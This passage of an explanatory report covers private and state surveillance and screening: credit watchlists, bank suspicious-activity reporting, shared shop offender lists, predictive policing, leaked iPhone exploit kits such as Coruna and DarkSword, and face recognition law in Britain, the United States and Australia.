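In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose inaccurate alerts had gone to businesses could sue over them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that federal courts can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has granted a right to sue without one. He reasoned that telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist resembles defamation, which courts have long treated as harmful, and compared an alert that no business has seen to an insulting letter kept in its writer's drawer. The other 6,332 could not recover damages for the risk that TransUnion might send their alerts out later, although the Court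 said a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent the harm. Only Ramirez could sue over TransUnion's faulty letters. SCOTUSblog noted that nobody had shown that the other recipients had even opened theirs.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberal members, wrote in dissent that the company's conduct was "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress" (quoted in Barker 2021, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*). The dissenters would have let Congress give people the right to sue over a false file. Justice Elena Kagan also asked why it would be speculative to think that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

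The numbers support Kagan. TransUnion sent out reports on 23% of the class in under seven months. At that rate, if everyone's chances had been equal, it would have sent out reports on about 58% within two years. That estimate is probably a bit high, since people often request their files when they are shopping for credit. But the risk to the other 6,332 class members was still large, so the majority's argument has to rest on the principle that an unrealised risk does not justify damages.

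The ruling matters for watchlists in general because most entries go unread most of the time, and a person can now win damages in federal court only after the alert has reached someone else. Thomas suggested that TransUnion might regret its victory, because people who cannot sue in federal court may be able to bring the same claims in state court.

### Banks that have to find suspects

Banks must refuse business with anyone on the Treasury's list. Other laws require them to look for suspects who are not on any list, and this is the largest example of delegated screening.

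An American bank must file a *suspicious activity report* when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves the proceeds of crime or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. Software first searches customers' transactions for patterns, typically a run of cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which banks must report cash regardless of suspicion. An analyst then checks the customer's history for an innocent explanation, such as a café's weekly takings. If the analyst finds none, the bank normally has 30 days to report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau.

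A bank that reports a customer commits a crime if it tells the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from being sued for filing it. Britain has a similar offence of "tipping off". A refused borrower can dispute a credit file, but a reported customer cannot find out that the report exists. The secrecy has a good reason, since a launderer who was warned would move the money.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed 640,000 reports, so analysts dismissed about 96% of the alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up about 4% of the reports, so probably only about one alert in 600 led to contact from an investigator. In 2017 Europol, the EU's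 police agency, estimated that investigators pursued about 10% of such reports in Europe.

Law enforcement agencies describe the reports as very useful, and point out that most of the suspects in some kinds of financial prosecution appear in them. Banks can still be right that few reports lead to further action, because the agencies are counting the share of prosecutions that involve a report, while the banks are counting the share of reports that are followed up. A report that nobody follows up may also help years later, when an officer searches for the same name. The industry pays for the reporting, so it has an interest in making the work look wasteful.

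A bank's incentives favour reporting too much. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A bank that closes an honest customer's account loses only that customer's business. A lender choosing a cut-off faces a similar problem, but here the penalty for reporting too little is much larger.

The law does not generally require a bank to close the account of someone it has reported, but keeping the account open means more monitoring and more reports. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts over concerns about financial crime in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator.

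"Debanking", as critics call these closures, became a political dispute in Britain in 2023, when the private bank Coutts closed the account of the politician Nigel Farage. He used his right to see his own data to obtain internal papers showing that staff had discussed his political views as well as his finances. The chief executive of NatWest, which owns Coutts, resigned. A law firm hired by NatWest concluded that the decision was lawful and mainly commercial, but criticised how the bank had handled it. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice of a closure and explain it in enough detail for the customer to challenge it. They are exempt if they suspect serious crime.

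In August 2025 President Trump ordered American regulators to look for politically motivated account closures and to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk in itself. That December one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reported that all nine of the largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, such as firearms and oil, between 2020 and 2023. Because its findings concern written policies on industries, they can't show why a bank closed any particular person's account. Secrecy rules often stop the bank from explaining, so when a customer suspects a political motive and the bank cites money-laundering law, often neither can prove it.

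Banks also buy lists of risky people from private compilers. World-Check, then owned by Thomson Reuters, put London's Finsbury Park Mosque in its terrorism category, although new trustees had taken over from followers of an extremist preacher in 2005. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014. The mosque sued for libel, and in 2017 Reuters apologised and paid it £10,000 in damages plus legal costs. Few people could have afforded to bring the case, and the mosque had to find out that World-Check existed before it could sue.

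### Offender lists that shops share

Shops have also started to share their suspicions about people, as Sainsbury's and its neighbours do through Facewatch. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, investigated Facewatch and concluded in 2023 that preventing crime gave it a legitimate reason to use people's facial data. During the investigation, the company agreed to focus on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences.

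In 2025 staff at two Home Bargains stores in Greater Manchester told Danielle Horan to leave because someone had reported her to Facewatch for stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll. She had paid for it, as the company accepted after she sent in proof. The cameras had recognised her correctly both times. Ramirez, by contrast, shared a name with a trafficker or terrorist whom the Treasury had good reason to list. Better matching would have prevented his problem, but it would only have made Horan's exclusion more reliable, because the accusation against her was false.

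A shared list spreads this kind of mistake because staff at the second shop know only that an earlier shop complained. A single shop that banned Horan would have lost her custom and might eventually have reviewed the footage, but the second shop gained nothing by doubting the first. Facewatch could reduce the problem by requiring shops to submit the till record with each accusation.

Auror, a company founded in New Zealand in 2012, lets retailers share records of incidents. Staff log what happened, who did it and which vehicle they used, and the software links reports that seem to concern the same person. Retailers argue that a small group of offenders commits a large share of thefts, and that no single store can see this pattern from its own records. Police forces also use the platform, though the Australian Federal Police stopped in 2023 after learning that officers had used it without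 a formal privacy assessment. SAFR Guard also lets retailers share offender lists.

### Selling predictions of crime

Some companies went further and sold forecasts of crimes nobody had yet reported. PredPol, founded in 2012 by academics who had worked with the Los Angeles police, forecast crime in squares 500 feet wide. Its method came from the study of earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks nearby. Burglars also tend to return to streets where they have succeeded. For each square, the software estimated the expected rate of crime at time *t* as

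λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where μ is the square's normal rate, *tᵢ* is the time of each past crime there, θ is the number of further crimes that each one is expected to set off, and ω is how fast that effect fades. A square with a high normal rate stays near the top of the list, and a recent burglary lifts another square for a while.

PredPol's founders and colleagues published a controlled trial in 2015, run with police in Los Angeles and Kent. The map squares chosen by the software contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by police analysts. The Markup, a news organisation, later compared 23,631 predictions the software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 with reported crimes, and fewer than 100 matched. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the forecasts. Both results can be true because a burglary in one small square during one shift is so rare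 that a forecast can be twice as good as an analyst's and still almost always be wrong. A department has to decide whether a success rate below 0.5% is worth an officer's time.

Critics also worried that the software would reproduce past policing patterns. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published method to drug arrests in Oakland, California, and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime because of this risk of bias. The objection is weaker for burglaries, which victims report, than for offences that police discover by looking for them.

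Los Angeles dropped PredPol's software in 2020, citing cost, and Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. The technique survived because SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors to police, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired some of its patents.

From 2013 Chicago police scored residents by their risk of being involved in a shooting, using a model built at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied the first version of the resulting list, which contained 426 people. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to find suspects. The department had abandoned the programme by early 2020.

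Private firms have bought forecasts about places for longer than police have. CAP Index, an American company founded in 1988, sells retailers, banks and property owners a crime score for an address, on a scale where the national average is 100 and the maximum is 2,000. A retailer may use the score to decide where to put guards or whether to open a branch. People in a high-scoring area may end up with more guards and fewer shops, although the scores do not put any individual on a list.

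## Hacking tools that moved from government suppliers to criminals

Sellers of crime scores and watchlist alerts work from existing records, while a hacking tool gives its user private information, such as the messages, photographs and passwords on a phone. This information is as useful to thieves as it is to detectives. By the end of 2025, criminals were breaking into iPhones with a kit that a surveillance company's customer had used about ten months earlier.

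### What governments buy, and from whom

Because a modern phone has several layers of protection, an intruder who relies on software flaws usually needs a series of exploits, which researchers call a *chain*. The most valuable exploits use a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker has had no chance to fix, usually because it doesn't know the flaw exists. Once the maker releases a fix, the exploit works only on devices that haven't been updated.

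Governments want exploits because encryption has closed off much of what they used to get from telephone companies. Police with a warrant can intercept an encrypted message but may be unable to read it, while the phones at either end display it in plain text. An agency that has an exploit also has a reason not to tell the maker about the flaw, since the maker would then fix it.

Some agencies, such as America's NSA, find flaws and write exploits themselves. Others buy from defence contractors that sell only to their own government and its allies, such as Trenchant, a division of the American company L3Harris that grew out of the firms Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. *Commercial surveillance vendors* sell finished hacking and spying tools, mainly to governments. The best known is NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. Brokers buy exploits and resell them. Operation Zero,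 a Russian broker, offered rewards for exploits against American software, according to MeriTalk.

Many of the people who make and trade government hacking tools work for private firms. The security company iVerify (2026) argues that sellers lose control of a capability once they sell it. iVerify sells phone protection, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the risk, but it supports its argument with a good example.

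### Coruna and its three known users

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits arranged in five chains, which together covered iPhones running iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. Google's researchers found parts of the kit over the course of a year, each time in use by a different actor.

| User, as Google describes it | When Google saw it | People attacked | Time since Apple fixed a key flaw |
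|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of an unnamed surveillance company | February 2025 | A few chosen targets | 13 months |
| Suspected Russian espionage group | Summer 2025 | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites | About 18 months |
| Profit-seeking group operating from China | End of 2025 | Any visitor to its fake websites with a vulnerable iPhone | About 23 months |

The suspected Russian group had hidden the kit on many Ukrainian sites, including online shops and sellers of industrial equipment, but attacked only certain visitors from one area. The criminals in China set up a very large number of fake sites, mostly about finance, and attacked visitors wherever they were. Unlike the Russian group's software, theirs searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account".

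The criminals could use the kit without having its developers' skill. On one site they installed a test version in which the developers' labels were still readable, and Google learned from those labels that the kit was probably called Coruna.

The code on the Ukrainian sites was identical to the code Google had captured in February, so somebody had copied or sold it. Independent discovery, which Schneier expected to spread the NSA's techniques, cannot explain this case. Google could not establish how the code had spread, but thought the case pointed to an active market in "second hand" exploits.

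Apple had fixed the key flaw on 22 January 2024, before all three of the uses Google saw. Anyone who had installed that update, iOS 17.3, or a later one was protected from Coruna. The later victims had old software, some because they would have ignored the prompt to update and others because their phones were too old for the newest system. Coruna shows that a professional kit can still be worth using against the general public nearly two years after the flaw has been fixed.

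iVerify estimated that the criminals' version had infected about 42,000 devices. According to Briefly's *A Possible US Government iPhone-Hacking Toolkit*, a summary of a WIRED story, the company asked a partner with access to network traffic to count connections to one of the criminals' servers, then worked out the number of devices from the volume. Connections are an indirect measure, and a single server could miss victims as well as count some twice. News reports have since turned the estimate into 42,000 phones from which criminals stole cryptocurrency, but a count of infections cannot show how many owners lost money.

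### Who built it

Google did not say who built the tools. It noted that the developers had written their code comments in native English, and that two of the exploits used flaws also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone hacking campaign that the Russian security firm Kaspersky uncovered in 2023. Neither detail identifies a country, because native English speakers work for many governments and two teams can exploit the same flaw separately.

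iVerify went further, and was not consistent about how far. Its press release of 3 March concluded that a nation-state had probably built the tools, and claimed "some evidence" that they were a leaked American framework. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), dated the same day, lists them as built by the United States without qualification. Rocky Cole, the company's co-founder, told WIRED that they were "very likely US government tools", in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026).

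Better evidence came from two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools. They told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Both spoke anonymously, and L3Harris's own records would be much stronger evidence than their recollections. Still, their account fits the English comments and the quality of the work, and an American contractor seems more likely than not to have built at least some of the kit.

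If so, it is unclear how the first user on Google's list, a surveillance company's customer, got the tool. Trenchant sells to the US government and its allies, so the customer may have been one of them, using the tool as intended, or may have bought a copy that had already leaked. Google has not named the customer or the surveillance company.

### The theft from Trenchant

At least one person, Peter Williams, took tools out of Trenchant. Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s and then joined Linchpin Labs, according to Uren (2025). That move was legal, and such moves are ordinary in this industry. He later became Trenchant's general manager.

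Over three years, a former general manager of a U.S. defense contractor stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to Operation Zero, whose clients include the Russian government. The tools were meant only for the United States and select allies. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes written contracts that provided for a payment on each sale and further payments for technical support.

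According to SecurityWeek, the contracts were worth up to $4 million, and Operation Zero paid $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, or about $160,000 a component. Williams admitted that the theft cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times what he received. A thief does not have to recover the cost of development, so he can sell an expensive capability to buyers who could never have afforded to create it. In Horowitz's terms, theft removes most of the financial intensity that would otherwise slow the capability's spread.

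Trenchant was slow to identify Williams as the seller. By October 2024 the FBI had told the company that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, and Trenchant had Williams oversee its internal investigation, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Zero Day also reported that he sold at least one tool to the Russians after learning that a broker in South Korea was using one he had sold them earlier, so he knew his buyer was passing the tools on.

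Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The same day, the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and several associates. The State Department's sanctions were the first under a law against the theft of American intellectual property, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", in a notice quoted in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, a post on a security forum.

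The prison sentence may well deter other managers with houses and families in the West. The sanctions probably matter less to a broker in Russia who already aims to sell outside NATO, although they make it riskier for foreign banks and researchers to deal with him.

Williams's theft is a plausible but unproven explanation of how the Coruna kit escaped. Trenchant probably built at least part of Coruna, Williams sold Trenchant's tools to a broker that supplies the Russian government, and a suspected Russian group had the kit by the summer of 2025. But the Justice Department's announcement does not mention Coruna, and the court documents do not specify what the eight components were, so they may or may not overlap with the kit's 23 exploits. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) describes the kit as "directly tied" to Williams, a stronger claim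 than the public evidence supports.

### The NSA's lost exploit

The US National Security Agency had already lost a tool in 2017, an exploit for Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue, with much worse results. According to iVerify, the agency used the exploit for years and chose not to tell Microsoft about the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained it. Microsoft learned of the flaw and released a fix in March, and the group published the exploit in April.

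In May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that copied itself between computers, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 150 countries, and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, so the first major misuse of the exploit was probably the work of another state, though it looked like crime. Six weeks later, a second destructive attack, NotPetya, used the same tool.

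Microsoft had released a fix about two months before WannaCry began. As with Coruna, the fix blocked the exploit for people who had installed it, but organisations with thousands of machines often need more than two months to test and install an update.

### DarkSword, the second kit

Google published its findings on another iPhone kit, DarkSword, 15 days after its report on Coruna, which makes it less likely that the two cases nine years apart were just bad luck.

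*The Proliferation of DarkSword* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) traces the kit to several users from November 2025. One group set up a fake Snapchat site to attack people in Saudi Arabia. The paper links PARS Defense, a Turkish commercial surveillance vendor, to attacks in Turkey that month, and a different customer of the vendor used the kit in Malaysia in January 2026. By December 2025, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword. iVerify (2026) reported that investigators found DarkSword through a suspicious address on the servers the group had used for Coruna.

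A version of DarkSword leaked onto the open internet about a week after researchers identified it, and more people began using it, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "iOS"* (2026). The timing does not prove that publicity caused the leak. Criminals took advantage of the public copy, which they could get without paying a broker. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, describe a criminal operation that buys online advertisements and attacks people who tap on them, using kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. They linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation between 12 May and 17 November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries.

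The pattern recurred faster with DarkSword, which took roughly six months to go from its first sighting to the start of the advertising campaign. Coruna had taken about ten months to go from Google's first sighting to criminals. Both figures understate how long the tools took to spread, because the tools are older than their first sightings. The code used against the Saudi targets did not account for a version of Apple's operating system that had been out for two months, and Google inferred that its author may have written it months before the attackers acquired it.

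DarkSword is weaker evidence that such tools start with the state, because nobody has established who built it. Google saw several customers and a suspected intelligence service using it within weeks of one another, which looks more like a market supplying many buyers at once than a secret getting out of one agency. Its victims were also in a different position, since DarkSword's exploits included zero-days and some early victims could not have protected themselves by updating. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all of them before the leak.

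iVerify's figures for 2026 give some idea of the result. About three quarters of the infections it detected involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, Smalley reports, and the rest involved spyware such as Pegasus, whose makers sell it only to governments. The company found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers, or about one in 930, and 0.7 per 1,000 scans on company devices. Its 2024 report had found Pegasus on 2.5 of every 1,000 devices, but spyware has not necessarily become rarer. Many of the people who checked their phones in 2024 had reason to think a government was after them, while the number of ordinary users has since quadrupled. Even now, people choose to run a scan, so the rate for all iPhone owners could be quite different.

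iVerify found devices infected with the two kits, but none of their owners had received a threat notification from Apple, according to *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026). iVerify suspects that Apple concentrates on attacks by governments and well-known spyware vendors. If so, Apple may warn a journalist whom a ministry hacks with Pegasus but not a shop assistant whom a gang hacks with Coruna.

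### Should agencies report the flaws they find?

WannaCry popularized the argument that if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have fixed it years earlier, and far fewer computers would have been open to attack in 2017. On this view, an agency that keeps a flaw secret so it can spy leaves its own country's hospitals exposed.

Intelligence officials reply that hacking a chosen target is much less intrusive than the alternatives, such as weakening encryption for everyone. They also argue that disclosing software flaws would be one-sided, since Russia and China would keep their own exploits. And if foreign agencies rely on different flaws, an agency that discloses one of its own loses a source of intelligence and protects almost nobody.

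That last point depends on how often others find the same flaw. If someone else finds it with probability *r* in any year, the chance that they have done so after *T* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, a flaw kept for five years has a 25% chance of becoming known to others. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) studied flaws reported in widely used software, mainly browsers and phones, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found more than once within a year. At those rates, the chance over five years is 56% to 67%. RAND's exploits are more like those an agency keeps, but its method missed rediscoveries that nobody made public. The true rate for a government stockpile may lie between the two estimates,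 and AI systems that search for flaws are likely to raise it.

Neither estimate counts theft, which is how others got EternalBlue and Trenchant's tools. If a given tool also had a 5% chance of being stolen each year, the five-year risk that others get it would rise from 25%, on RAND's figure, to 42%. The 5% is invented, and no agency publishes a real figure, but officials who count only rediscovery leave out the risk that has done the most visible damage.

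Coruna is weak evidence for earlier disclosure, because Apple had already fixed the key flaw before any of the known attacks and the criminals still found victims. An earlier report to Apple would have given people more time to update, which would have helped those who update late but not those who never update. Disclosure helps more when no fix exists yet, as was the case for DarkSword's first targets.

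In the United States, under a charter published in November 2017, six months after WannaCry, officials from several departments, not just the agency that found a software flaw, weigh whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for a time. They periodically review the flaws they keep. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it has an important exception for agreements with suppliers and foreign partners, which can restrict what the government may disclose. A tool bought from a contractor can therefore be exempt from a rule that would cover the same tool written inside the NSA.

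The case for disclosure is strongest once an agency knows that a tool has got out. By then its opponents may be using the tool or watching for it, so secrecy is less useful, and ordinary users are in much more danger. Microsoft received a warning in time to release a fix before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The FBI knew by October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of Trenchant's tools. When the Justice Department and the Treasury announced the punishments 16 months later, neither mentioned any warning to the companies whose software those tools could break into.

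## Whether private users are less accountable than the state

Criminals who break into phones with Coruna face consequences only if police catch them. The comparison between state and private users is closer when both act lawfully, as the police and Sainsbury's do when they scan the same people in Dalston. Critics often assume that the shop has fewer duties than the police. Testing this means comparing their accountability on six questions: what legal ground each needs, whether it must tell people, who can see its records, who oversees it, where people can appeal, and what they can win.

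The answers depend on the country. This table covers the general position for face recognition and similar screening.

| | British police | British shop | American police | American firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Common-law powers; strict necessity for law enforcement | Usually a substantial public interest in preventing unlawful acts | Constitutional limits; few specific statutes | None in most states; consent in Illinois |
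| Notice | Published policy and signs | Signs and a privacy notice | Often none | Usually none for cameras; required after a refusal based on a credit report |
| Access to records | Freedom of information and requests for one's own data, with exemptions | Requests for one's own data | Public-records laws, with exemptions | One's own credit file; more under some state laws |
| Oversight | Data regulator, biometrics commissioner, courts | Data regulator, courts | Courts, legislatures, some inspectors general | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general |
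| Appeal | Police complaints system; judicial review | The firm, then the data regulator or a court | Internal complaint; court | A dispute over a credit report; otherwise the firm |
| Remedy | Court can strike down a policy; damages | Damages; regulator's orders and fines | Injunctions; damages limited by immunity | Damages where a statute allows them; regulator's orders |

### The American Constitution and private firms

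The gap between state and private users is widest in American constitutional law, where constitutional limits mostly bind only government. This principle is called the *state action doctrine*. The Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection, lists things that "No State shall" do. In the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not let Congress stop private inns and theatres from turning away Black customers. Congress banned that discrimination in 1964, relying on its power over interstate commerce.

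In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court listed three exceptions in which a private body can count as the state: it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, the government compels it to act, or the two act jointly. A shop that scans its customers fits none of these, and shop security has never been exclusively a government function.

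Constitutional limits can apply to screening that the government delegates to private companies. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test staff for drugs after serious accidents and permitted tests in other situations. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, applied even to the optional tests, because the government had strongly encouraged them and wanted the results. It still ruled against the workers because it found the tests reasonable.

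Encouragement has to be fairly strong to have this effect, and the Fourth Circuit did not find encouragement that strong in the government's sharing of its terrorist watchlist.

Defenders of the doctrine usually argue that if the constitution governed every private decision, judges would have to supervise guest lists and hiring. Legislatures can write rules for the private choices that matter most, as Congress did for credit reports and housing. That division of labour is reasonable when legislatures act, but most American legislatures have not written rules for face recognition in shops.

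Public-records laws have about the same limit. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, and each state has its own law for state and local bodies. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the 20 largest American retailers whether they used face recognition. Eighteen refused to answer and one said no, according to Privacy SOS's *Who is watching your face?* on the ACLU of Massachusetts's site. The same organisation had used a records request to a police department in Plymouth, Massachusetts, to obtain documents in which a vendor admitted that its tool might work only about 30% of the time.

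Records held by a government contractor can also be out of the public's reach. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court refused access to the raw data of a federally funded diabetes study because the researchers held it and no agency had obtained it. Outsiders therefore often learn about private surveillance from the government agencies that use it. For example, the public learned from a Texas sheriff's records that the sheriff could search license plate readers at Lowe's stores, while Lowe's had no duty to publish anything similar.

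### Europe's split between data and human rights

In Europe, data protection law binds both private users and the state. Shops and banks follow the GDPR, while police follow parallel rules for law enforcement. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, requires public and private users to assess the risks before every deployment and explain why they ruled out less intrusive options (ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*). They can rarely avoid these requirements by obtaining consent. In the ICO's example, a gym that admits only members who agree to a face scan doesn't have valid consent because the members have no real choice.

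The European Convention on Human Rights binds states. In Britain, the Human Rights Act 1998 lets people sue public authorities for breaching it, and private bodies only when they perform a public function. The Convention can still apply indirectly to private surveillance, because a state may have a duty to protect people from it. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), supermarket cashiers whose employer had filmed them with hidden cameras had to bring their case against Spain, for failing to protect them. They lost because the European Court of Human Rights found that the Spanish courts had weighed their privacy properly.

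### Two sets of rules on a British high street

Shaun Thompson's case shows how useful the extra human-rights route is. In February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to scan and whom to look for.

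The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). In an earlier case, *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police lacked clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The Met's policy has such criteria. It allows scanning only for its stated purposes, such as policing crime hotspots, or in places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. Senior officers must also assess whether each deployment is proportionate.

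This scrutiny was real but limited. The judges considered a policy that the Met adopted more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants did not ask them to decide whether the scanning was proportionate, or whether it met the police's duty to consider racial equality. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that the claimants planned to appeal.

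No customer could bring an equivalent challenge to Sainsbury's policy, because judicial review covers public bodies. The shopper whom staff wrongly ejected could complain to the ICO or sue under data protection law, but he could not ask a court to strike down the chain's watchlist rules as too vague.

In a post on the law blog Inforrm, William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, argues that all live face recognition in public places should be restricted to law enforcement purposes, regardless of "who is behind the camera". He explains that police may already use face recognition only for such purposes, which include investigating crimes and protecting public security. Shops generally rely on a public interest in preventing "unlawful acts", which include civil wrongs as well as crimes. Some shops have used the technology to remove people who broke house rules, and some have admitted to listing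 "troublemakers".

Page accepts that his proposal would change little for most retailers, since they already cite theft and violence. It would not have helped Danielle Horan, whom a shop listed for a theft she had not committed, because theft passes his test. The proposal deals with why a shop may scan people, but nobody independent had checked the accusation against Horan, and a common legal purpose would not by itself provide such a check.

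The government at first wanted its new biometrics rules to cover only law enforcement. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), which opened on 4 December, proposed leaving shops and nightclubs under existing data protection law, though ministers would consider whether these businesses should have regard to the new rules. The Home Office acknowledged in the paper that a resident of Croydon would typically have to read four pieces of legislation and a national guidance document, as well as local policies, to understand police scanning on the high street.

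Several respondents objected to the narrow scope. The campaign group Statewatch, in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, called for broad prohibitions on live face recognition that would apply equally to public and private users. In a paper on the UK government website, the biometrics commissioner also wanted the regime to cover private organisations that do law enforcement work.

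On 4 November 2026 the government announced that police use of face recognition will be subject to a specific statute, a legal code of practice and an independent watchdog. The watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Businesses that use face recognition against crime will get a separate legal code. In its formal response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026), the government extends the main framework to other public bodies and promises "consistency" between police and private rules, while recognising that police and private users are in different legal positions.

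Shops were outside the reform and are now to get a code of their own, which is less than the single regime Page wanted. How much less depends on enforcement. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how anyone would enforce compliance in the commercial sector. In mid-November the government had yet to put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new framework, before Parliament. The two existing sets of rules still apply until the new ones take effect.

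### Bunnings and the necessity test

Australia has gone further than Britain in testing whether a particular firm needed face recognition. Bunnings, a hardware chain, scanned the faces of everyone who entered 62 of its stores in Victoria and New South Wales at various times between November 2018 and November 2021, and compared them with a list of people it linked to violence, organised theft and other misconduct. An employee checked each match before anyone acted.

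On 19 November 2024, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act. Face data used for identification is "sensitive information", which a firm normally needs consent to collect. Shoppers had not consented, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner said in its release *Bunnings breached Australians' privacy with facial recognition tool* that they would not have known about the scanning. Kind ordered the company not to repeat the practice, to publish a statement, and to destroy the data after a year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling on investigation into Bunnings Group Ltd use of facial recognition technology*.

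Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which partly overturned the finding on 4 February 2026. The dispute turned on two exceptions to the consent rule. A firm may collect sensitive information without consent if it reasonably believes this is necessary to lessen a serious threat to someone's safety, or to take appropriate action against suspected unlawful activity. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the tribunal considered three things:

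- suitability, or whether face recognition was an effective response to repeat offenders;
- alternatives, or whether a less intrusive method could do the job;
- proportionality, or whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

Kind had considered the same three factors and reached the opposite answer, partly because Kind and the tribunal applied different tests. Kind asked whether the scanning was necessary, and the tribunal asked whether Bunnings could reasonably have believed that it was. Such a belief can be reasonable but mistaken. If a shop has good grounds to think cameras will reduce assaults, and a careful trial later shows no effect, the cameras were never necessary, but the shop's belief was reasonable until the results came out.

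The facts also helped Bunnings. Its stores are large, have several entrances, including some for vehicles, and stock tools such as axes and drills. The system deleted unmatched faces after an average of 4.17 milliseconds. The tribunal called the intrusion significant, but accepted that the company could scan people for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers.

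The company lost on nearly everything else. The tribunal agreed with Kind that holding someone's data for even 4.17 milliseconds counts as collecting it. Bunnings had argued that its system produced only a string of numbers, but the tribunal held that turning a face into numbers is also collection, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC*, a law firm's commentary. It upheld the findings that the company's privacy policy was inadequate and that it should have formally assessed the risks. The company's notices, including slim signs at the entrance and a single poster inside, were also inadequate. The tribunal told Bunnings to take reasonable steps to notify customers, as iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed* reported.

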